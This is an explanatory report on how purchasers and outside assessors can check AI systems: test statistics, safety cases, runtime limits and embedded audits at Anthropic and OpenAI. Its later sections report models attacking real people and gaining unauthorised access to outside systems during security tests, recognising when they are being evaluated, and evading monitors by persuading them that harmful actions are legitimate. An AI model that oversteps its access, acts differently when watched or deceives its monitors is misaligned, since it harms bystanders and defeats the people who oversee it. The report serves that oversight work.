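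The first flaw makes scores too high and the second makes them too low, so a purchaser can't correct a published score by always adjusting it in one direction. A checker with no ties to the vendor could have rerun the whole benchmark, got the same score and correctly reported that the vendor's claim about the score was accurate, even though the score was a poor guide to how well the vendor's AI fixes bugs. In the mathematical model, *t* is 1 for any fault that the benchmark can't reveal, however many organisations run it.

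### What a checker should vary

Technical independence requires separate people and, where feasible, separate tools, but separate people can still choose the same tests as the vendor. A checker should therefore find out how the vendor tested the product and test it differently.

The data is the easiest thing to change. The hospital that wants an AI assistant for patients' messages could ask its own nurses to write test messages based on the questions they receive, and never publish them. It should use new messages for each round of testing, because a vendor may keep the messages its system receives and later train on them.

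The checker should also test its tools before relying on them. Running an automatic test on a few dozen answers that experts know to be right will soon show whether it rejects good work. Comparing tools built by different organisations can also reveal faults. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) ran the same data through nine commercial packages that process seismic surveys for the oil industry. Their results agreed to six significant figures at the start of the calculation but to only one by the end. All the companies had written testing policies, some of them exceptionally thorough. If the results had agreed throughout, that would have been weaker evidence, since all nine packages could have contained the same mistake.

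People need to check AI graders even when the graders agree. Sending a pharmacist only the disputed drafts saves money, but then nobody will see an error that all the graders share. The pharmacist should also read a random sample of the drafts that every grader approved.

The choice of methods matters as much as the choice of graders. A dangerous combination of two rare drugs might never come up in thousands of ordinary messages, but a pharmacist working from a list of known interactions could test it right away. The same pharmacist might not notice that patients misread a phrase that is clear to medical staff, but interviews with patients would reveal it. Records from hospitals that already use the product can expose problems that neither method would find, and they are less affected by test awareness.

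A purchaser can also measure how much two checks overlap. The hospital could add 20 drafts with known dosing errors to the pile and have both the vendor's graders and its own checker read them. If each misses four, and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If the errors were all equally hard to spot, three or more shared misses would happen by chance only about once in 75 trials. That result would suggest that the checker tends to miss the same errors as the vendor's graders, and that the hospital should pay for a different kind of check before buying more of the same.

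## What can be checked when a system's behaviour cannot be fully specified?

Even if the hospital's checker uses different people, data and tools from the vendor's, it may lack the written specification of correct behaviour that NASA's checkers have. Nobody has written down what a correct reply would be for most of the messages the assistant will receive. Without such a specification, some standard methods of checking safety-critical software lose most of their value. Others still work, but they prove less than a purchaser might assume.

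### Tracing requirements and measuring code coverage

NASA's checkers can trace a requirement for a heater forward to code and tests, and trace any piece of code back to a requirement. The backward trace isn't possible with a trained model, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights, numbers that training adjusts together. The hospital might require that the assistant never recommend more than four grams of paracetamol a day, and a tester can write messages that try to elicit a higher dose. But engineers can't generally identify the weights that implement that rule, and the weights that help produce a dose also help produce a greeting. A checker can therefore link the requirement to a test, but can't list the parts of the model that serve no requirement. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), accepts that developers may be unable to describe such a system's behaviour fully by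 breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems.

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Code that no test has run is a clear warning. But the code that runs a language model is mostly a loop of arithmetic on the weights, and the test message "Hello" runs nearly all of it. The vendor could truthfully report almost complete coverage without having tested anything about overdoses. Counting how many of the model's artificial neurons became active wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has specified what any one neuron should do.

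Both methods remain useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that looks up a patient's record or switches on the overdose filter.

For the model itself, EASA wants evidence about how the developer collected, selected and labelled the training data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. This could work well for a company that trains a small model to recognise runways. It is less practical for the hospital, whose vendor may have built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model and never seen the training data. Even good data do not guarantee that a model learns the right behaviour, so someone still has to test whether it did.

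### What a run of clean tests proves

Testing can put a ceiling on how often a model fails, even if nobody understands how the model works. The formula for a run of clean drafts gives this ceiling for any number of tests. If failures occur independently at a rate *p*, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce *n* clean tests in a row only 5% of the time:

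(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a checker reads 3,000 drafts and finds no dangerous error, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a million drafts would contain 1,000 dangerous ones. The last column of the table assumes a pharmacist needs two minutes to read each draft.

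| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 100,000 hours |

These rates are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. One failure in the run raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ *n*. If the vendor fixes the fault, the count restarts with new messages, because rerunning the old ones shows only that the vendor fixed a fault it already knew about. The limit is also higher if the pharmacist misses dangerous drafts. With half of them missed, it is 0.2% for a run of 3,000 in which no failures were found.

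Testing would take far too long to show that aircraft control software is as reliable as it must be. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such software would run for about ten billion hours before it failed. That is more than a million years for one copy running day and night, or 114 years for 10,000 copies.

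Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already removed. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

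Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free run justifies. Someone who starts with no firm opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for *t* hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours. Confidence in a billion hours of safe operation therefore takes roughly a billion hours of evidence, so testing cannot establish that software is this reliable, though it may well be. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar products, and found none strong enough to make up the difference.

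Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The expected time to the first failure is approximately

test time ≈ *R* × *K* × *t* ÷ *P*

where *R* is the time each test takes, *K* is how often inputs arrive in real use, *t* is the length of the mission and *P* is the acceptable chance of failure. With a tenth of a second per test, a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years. A system that receives one input a day would need about 16 months.

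The hospital's assistant partly fits this exception, because a vendor can run thousands of test messages at once. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, and that this can take much longer than producing it. Suppose the assistant will draft 1,000 replies a day and the hospital wants no more than one dangerous draft a year, a rate of one in 365,000. To check that rate, the hospital would need about 1.1 million test drafts with no dangerous ones among them, which would take one pharmacist 18 years to read. An AI grader would be faster, but it may make the same errors as the assistant.

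Testing can support more modest targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore, who worked for Britain's defence laboratory, also warns that standards are unlikely to require such numbers, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A purchaser should therefore ask for a measured failure rate wherever feasible, even if no rule requires it.

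### Operating conditions and attackers

The 3 ÷ *n* rule applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the operating conditions. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 3,000 clean test messages concern children. The ceiling for those messages alone is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If the children's clinic starts using the assistant and half of all messages come from parents, the overall ceiling of 0.1% is no longer reliable.

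A vendor can easily produce 3,000 messages by rewording each of 100 questions 30 times. If the model handles one version of a question correctly, it will probably handle most of the others, so the run may provide little more evidence than 100 separate tests. That would put the ceiling on the failure rate near 3%. The purchaser should ask how many different situations the tests covered, as well as how many tests there were.

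Neither correction helps against an attacker, who doesn't pick messages at random. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets past the overdose filter, someone who tries 1,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. That person can then reuse it and post it online, and the filter could fail almost every time for anyone who copies it. Testers who simulate attacks therefore need to record how much effort they made, and a clean result supports only the claim that attackers like them failed in the time they had.

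### Test awareness

A model can detect signs that it is being tested even when people notice no difference between the test and operating conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of rounds in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

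The figure shows that testers can't assume this model will mistake a test for real use. It doesn't show that the model was 96% certain it was being tested, because considering a possibility is different from believing it. It also doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. The figure would mean less if the model often considered the same possibility while talking to real users, since that would not distinguish tests from real use. AISI's test looked for misbehaviour in an early version of the model, so the rate for ordinary messages from patients could be much lower.

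Even so, a rate that high would invalidate the hospital's calculation. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 messages, only 120 would show how it behaves when it expresses no suspicion. With no failures in those 120, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.5%, not 0.1%. The model may also recognise some of the 120 as tests without writing that down.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, even if it does not write this down. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked such activity to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) fairly criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.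 A purchaser needs to know whether the model would have behaved worse without the suspicion, and by how much. The awareness is harmless if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance.

The effect can also go the other way, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things it would avoid in real life. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its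 belief that it was in a test can't fully explain the behaviour.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. If two expert organisations can't settle this, a hospital is unlikely to. But it can still follow Järviniemi and colleagues, who advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The hospital should therefore count a failed test heavily against a model and give a passed test less weight than the formula implies.

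The hospital could also give the assistant real messages for a few months, with the patients' consent, while nurses continue to write every reply. A pharmacist would read the assistant's unused drafts. The messages would come from real operating conditions and contain no invented scenario that the model could detect. But the trial would produce few examples of rare emergencies, and none of an attack unless someone tried one.

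### Listing what must never happen

Even if nobody can describe every good reply, the hospital can list outcomes it must prevent. The assistant must not recommend a dangerous dose, reassure a patient who describes symptoms of a heart attack, or reveal another patient's records. Each item is a small specification that testers can target directly instead of waiting for the problem to turn up in ordinary messages.

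A NASA experiment from the early 2000s shows how important it is to word the list precisely. NASA wanted Mars rovers to carry out plans without waiting for commands from Earth, but autonomous software has to handle so many different scenarios that traditional testing becomes less effective. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues gave the code of an experimental rover to four teams of two people. One team used conventional testing, and the other three each used a different kind of advanced tool. The researchers had planted faults taken from the developers' records, and the teams spent 16 hours on each of three versions of the code.

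One tool looked for deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. Brat and colleagues report that it easily found all the planted deadlocks of the circular kind it was built to catch. The teams also found up to 18 previously unknown faults, 15 of which were mistakes in how the rover carried out its plans, which the deadlock tool was not designed to detect. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment involved too few people to rank the methods in general. But it illustrates that a checker can search very thoroughly for a fault that someone has defined exactly and still miss other faults.

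People wrote the rover's code by hand, and its plans had exact meanings. For example, a plan could require the second drive to start within ten seconds of the end of the first. The rule "Never give dangerous advice" has no exact meaning, but the hospital can make part of it exact by using a short conventional program to compare every dose in a draft with the maximum in a drug database. A clinician has to judge whether a draft wrongly reassures a patient.

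The main weakness of any such list is that it may omit something important. To reduce omissions, UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles whose third edition appeared in 2023, gives developers long lists of topics they must consider, including hazards that earlier projects overlooked. These prompts help most with problems that someone has seen before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the same weakness by including, as one of the main claims in its argument, that the company has considered enough of the ways its models could cause harm. An outside checker can then challenge that assumption directly, though stating it doesn't make it true.

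### Narrowing the range of use

A purchaser can also reduce what needs checking by restricting how the system is used. Self-driving companies limit their vehicles to certain roads, speeds and weather, and under UL 4600 the safety argument should cover those conditions. EASA also wants evidence that an AI system works within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal conditions and unusual cases inside it. Its suggested questions for companies include what the system should not be used for.

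Narrowing the range of messages the assistant handles makes testing much more informative. If the hospital spreads 3,000 tests evenly over 30 kinds of messages, each kind gets 100 tests, and even if all of them pass, the failure rate for that kind could be up to 3%. If it limits the assistant to three kinds, such as appointments, test preparation and routine refills, each gets 1,000 tests, and the upper limit falls to 0.3%.

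Keeping the system inside the range is difficult. A car company can decide where its vehicles drive, but a contract that limits the assistant to appointments can't stop a patient from adding "and my chest hurts" to a question about parking. A person or another AI model has to recognise that message as out of range, and if a model does it, that model needs testing too.

Boundaries are easier to enforce when they depend on facts in the hospital's records. The hospital's ordinary software can check a patient's date of birth and clinic before it passes a message to the assistant, and engineers can verify that check in the usual way. They can't verify a boundary based on the message's topic this way. The hospital should therefore rely on its records where it can, and send anything doubtful to a nurse.

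European aviation guidance on AI is still developing. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue of its concept paper on AI and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Earlier guidance covered systems that assist people or work with them. The new proposal adds advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In November 2025 EASA separately proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A purchaser can use the agency's questions now, but a vendor can't yet cite this framework as a settled standard for advanced automation.

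### Limits outside the model

The hospital can use conventional software to restrict what the assistant can do. The software might let the assistant read only the record of the patient who wrote, and block it from sending messages. If the hospital later lets an AI agent order supplies, the payment system could cap the agent's spending at $500 a day. Engineers can specify these limits exactly, trace them to code and test every branch without having to predict what the model will try to do. A working cap limits losses through that account to about $15,000 a month, however the agent behaves.

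Limits also combine with testing better than two similar checkers combine with each other. Suppose clean tests show that the model attempts a forbidden action in at most one case in 1,000, and the checker puts the chance that the limit has any flaw at 1%. The forbidden action can happen only if the model attempts it and the limit is flawed, so its probability in any one case is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

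or one in 100,000. Simple multiplication was far too optimistic for two checkers because the same hard faults got past both. A flawless limit stops hard and easy cases alike, so that problem doesn't arise. Engineers use similar reasoning for safety systems that pair a complex component with a very simple one.

The calculation has weak points. The 1% is a judgement based on reviewing the design, not a measurement. If the limit is flawed, it may stop nothing, and failures would then occur at the full rate of one in 1,000. That rate could itself be too low if the assistant recognised the tests and behaved better during them. A single mistaken assumption, for example about which network the assistant can reach, could make both numbers wrong.

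Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Telling a model about a limit doesn't enforce it, and a tester who tried to open an outside website from the same environment would probably have discovered the error within minutes.

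Finding the consequences afterwards was much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

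AISI's incident in July had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs they used it against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk security tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during the tests and reconsidering how it designs them. In the terms used for the infusion pump, AISI had a validation problem because the permission matched its specification but the specification was unsafe, whereas Anthropic's partner had a verification problem because the system did not match its description.

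Human approval is the limit that hospitals are most likely to choose, and it is easy to overestimate. Engineers can verify that no message leaves without a nurse's click, but not that the nurse has read it. If a nurse approves 200 drafts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the nurse will see about one dangerous draft a week, and most people would start to skim. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. The hospital could measure how often nurses catch dangerous drafts by occasionally adding a known one to the queue, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching a patient.

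Many developers also use one AI model to watch another and block harmful actions. This can help, but a trained monitor has no complete specification either, so it too needs statistical testing. Monitoring may also be becoming less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

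These limits cannot prevent harm done through a permitted action. The assistant must be able to write drafts, and a draft with the wrong dose needs no extra permission and costs nothing to produce. Limits work best for agents that spend money, change records or run programs, and least well for systems whose main output is advice.

### Safety cases and their independent review

Each of these substitutes covers only part of the risk, so someone has to argue that together they are enough. A safety case makes that argument explicit. For the hospital, the top claim might be that the assistant won't seriously harm patients when it drafts routine replies for adults. The supporting claims would be that the range checks work, that dangerous doses are rare, that the database check catches most of them and that nurses catch most of the rest. The safety case would cite evidence for each claim.

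UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to make a safety case, an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An independent assessor must then review the argument. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. This approach suits technology for which nobody can write a fixed list of tests. It also leaves the developer a lot of freedom, so the result depends heavily on how rigorously the assessor challenges the argument.

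A long argument can sound more convincing than it is. If a hospital's case needs eight claims to be true and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true could be as low as 60%. If doubts about the claims are independent, it is about 66%. Backup measures can improve these odds, because the conclusion may then hold even if one claim is false. An assessor should work out which claims must be true for the conclusion to hold and spend most of the time on those.

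Anthropic's August 2026 report has the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the details of how it trained these ones, and tests of their behaviour. Other claims concern what would happen if the models were misaligned anyway, so the argument doesn't depend on a single line of reasoning. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment, but a model's opinion of the argument for its own safety is not independent evidence.

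METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the company's arguments from outside. In March 2026, after seeing the unredacted report and other materials, it published a review of the case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about the behaviour tests, because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. Part of its confidence came from the public's use of the model for weeks without a major incident, which was not part of the company's argument.

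A later discovery partly confirmed METR's suspicion. The January incident that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model. It had happened before METR's review, but neither organisation knew about it during the review. The incident was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute their shared conclusion, but it shows that an independent assessor who reviews a developer's evidence can miss an event the developer hasn't found.

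After the incidents became known, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for its September models. A safety case that nobody ever revises downwards would be worth little, so the change is somewhat reassuring about the process, though not about the models. The ratings are hard for a purchaser to use because neither comes with a number like the one the 3 ÷ *n* rule provides.

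A review's depth matters as much as its conclusion, because a reader who knows only that "METR reviewed the safety case" can't tell whether the assessors examined raw test results or a finished argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms in future. A separate review by METR (2026) dealt with Anthropic's case about models that automate AI research.

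A safety case also needs conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. UL 4600 requires developers to keep measuring whether the claims in the case remain true once vehicles are on the road. For the hospital, the conditions might be that the vendor hasn't changed the model, that only adult clinics use the assistant, and that nurses catch at least 18 of every 20 dangerous drafts planted in the queue. If nurses catch only 12 of every 20 one month, the hospital should stop relying on their approval until it finds out why, even if no patient has been harmed.

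## What have outside checks of frontier AI developers covered and found?

A hospital can plant dangerous drafts to see whether its nurses catch them, but like most outsiders, it can't read an AI developer's private risk reports or question the people who trained the model. During 2026, several developers gave outside checkers much more access than before, and the checkers have begun to publish their findings.

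### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI developer deserves. An AAL grades the audit, mainly by how much the auditor had to take on trust, whereas an integrity level sets how much checking a system should get.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more unpublished information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

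Suppose the hospital's vendor claims that fewer than one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous dosing error. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model the vendor hands over and report an error rate, trusting that this is the model on sale. An AAL-2 auditor could compare that rate with the vendor's unpublished test results and ask the engineers about any difference. An AAL-4 auditor would need proof that nobody had hidden worse results.

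In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", which implies they thought most outside assessments fell short of it. Most assessors worked from public products and documents, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a bad result. Brundage and colleagues recommended at least AAL-1 audits across frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

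Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, the top level, because ruling out deception means proving that something doesn't exist. An auditor can confirm a training run from its records, but confirming that there were no others would require accounting for everything the company's computers had been doing. Secrecy is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive to share and summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to trust that system. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on such methods, and the leading developers to try AAL-3 audits before AAL-4 ones.

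### METR inside Anthropic

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the pilot went beyond testing public products, because each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning.

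Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

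Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. It withholds the designs because METR also works with competitors, so a leak could be damaging, and because the designs usually matter little for assessing risk. It can make exceptions when they do matter. The six work under an enforceable contract and separately from METR's other staff.

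Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow question requires | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including how Anthropic trains models and runs its safeguards | The same as in tier 2 |

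In October, METR was the only evaluator in tier 3. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But it has the final say on whether information falls into one of the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. If Anthropic used that power too freely, outsiders would have to learn of it from METR, which keeps the right to describe the access it received.

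People call METR's team "embedded", meaning that its staff work in Anthropic's offices but are not Anthropic employees. In 1993, the National Research Council used the word for checkers who worked for the developer and were not, strictly speaking, independent.

METR is largely financially independent of AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to soften a finding to keep a client. However, AI companies give it extensive free use of their models, which they could withdraw.

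Managerial independence is weaker. METR writes its own conclusions, but the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic decides disputes about redactions. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The terms don't answer this objection. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but banks can't dismiss those examiners.

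Gyges also called METR too closely tied to the company and too thinly staffed. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor might have to step aside over such ties. It is hard to judge understaffing from a headcount, since NASA's checkers are also vastly outnumbered and cope by ranking what to look at. But six people can't read the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched after its security incidents, so they depend on the company's searches or on tools that read the transcripts for them.

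That limits their technical independence too. METR brings its own people and methods, but it works with Anthropic's records and systems. If a log omits an incident, METR's analysis will probably miss it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. The consultancy Accenture and its AI division, Faculty, will test models, simulate attacks and check safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic says such money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

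Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team that does the work may feel less secure, because its budget and jobs could depend on Anthropic renewing the contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The table compares the terms of these agreements with those at Anthropic.

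| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wide, except for the kinds of information Anthropic holds back | Narrower access than METR has | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI |
| Developer's power over reports | Can require redactions in set categories, but can't veto | More than it has over METR's reports | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
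| Money | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR's donors, for METR's share of the work |

A clear advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different specialities are less likely to miss a fault than one would be. Goodfire, for example, studies how models work internally, while METR has mostly tested what models can do.

The main weakness of these assessments is their agreed scope. An assessor allowed to examine only one safeguard can publish everything it finds and still give readers a false impression of the safeguards as a whole. Delays matter more for AI than for spacecraft, because a finding that arrives three months late may describe a model that customers no longer use. A purchaser should therefore read an assessment's scope and dates before its conclusions, and ask who paid for it.

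In October 2026, a month before the announcement, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### Whether staff can speak to checkers

A checker with good access to documents still needs people to explain them. At Boeing, the employees who noticed the weaknesses in MCAS never told the regulator. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what AI company staff can safely tell a checker.

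On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

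The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to punish employees who leak secrets, and an employee who talks to a checker isn't necessarily acting properly. But whichever side is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious, because engineers who don't know what they're allowed to share will tend to say less. METR could lose useful information this way even if OpenAI never refuses a request.

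Clear written permission would reduce the problem. Anthropic advised employees to treat METR's team like colleagues, with a short list of excluded subjects, so they at least know what is allowed. This guidance doesn't show how the company would treat someone who told METR something embarrassing.

### What METR and SecureBio found at Anthropic

The published findings so far mostly come from reviews that began under older terms, which gave Anthropic more control. METR's October review of the misalignment section in the company's August risk report is one of these. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

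A rating that rests on good safeguards might still hold for the next model, but one that rests on limited ability won't hold for a much more capable model. METR also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

Anthropic had used a benchmark of how well its models can act unnoticed to help judge whether they could evade its internal monitoring. METR pointed out that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. A model later used tactics of this kind in a real incident.

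The reviewers had also read unpublished parts of the report, including examples of worrying behaviour by earlier models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR considered two possible routes to sabotaging safety research more dangerous, and the monitoring weaker, than a purchaser would have gathered from the public version. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have testers try to get around the monitoring system as a whole.

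Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. METR released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February case about automated research, with an appendix on the differences. The second version reflected revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

The clearest test of a specific claim concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In August the company said publicly that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" is a correct description of that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have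 been more informative.

METR then ran its own investigation from 12 August to 29 October. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training progress and time with researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

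The estimate is very uncertain. One part of it comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Overall, neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team.

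METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase in pace to AI, though it called this a subjective judgement. If the pace doubled, other causes would have raised it by only about a fifth. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The polls are loose evidence, and they measure individual speed rather than overall pace. An engineer can write an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the computers to run it. If a vendor's claim about productivity comes from a staff survey, a purchaser should ask how the finished product changed.

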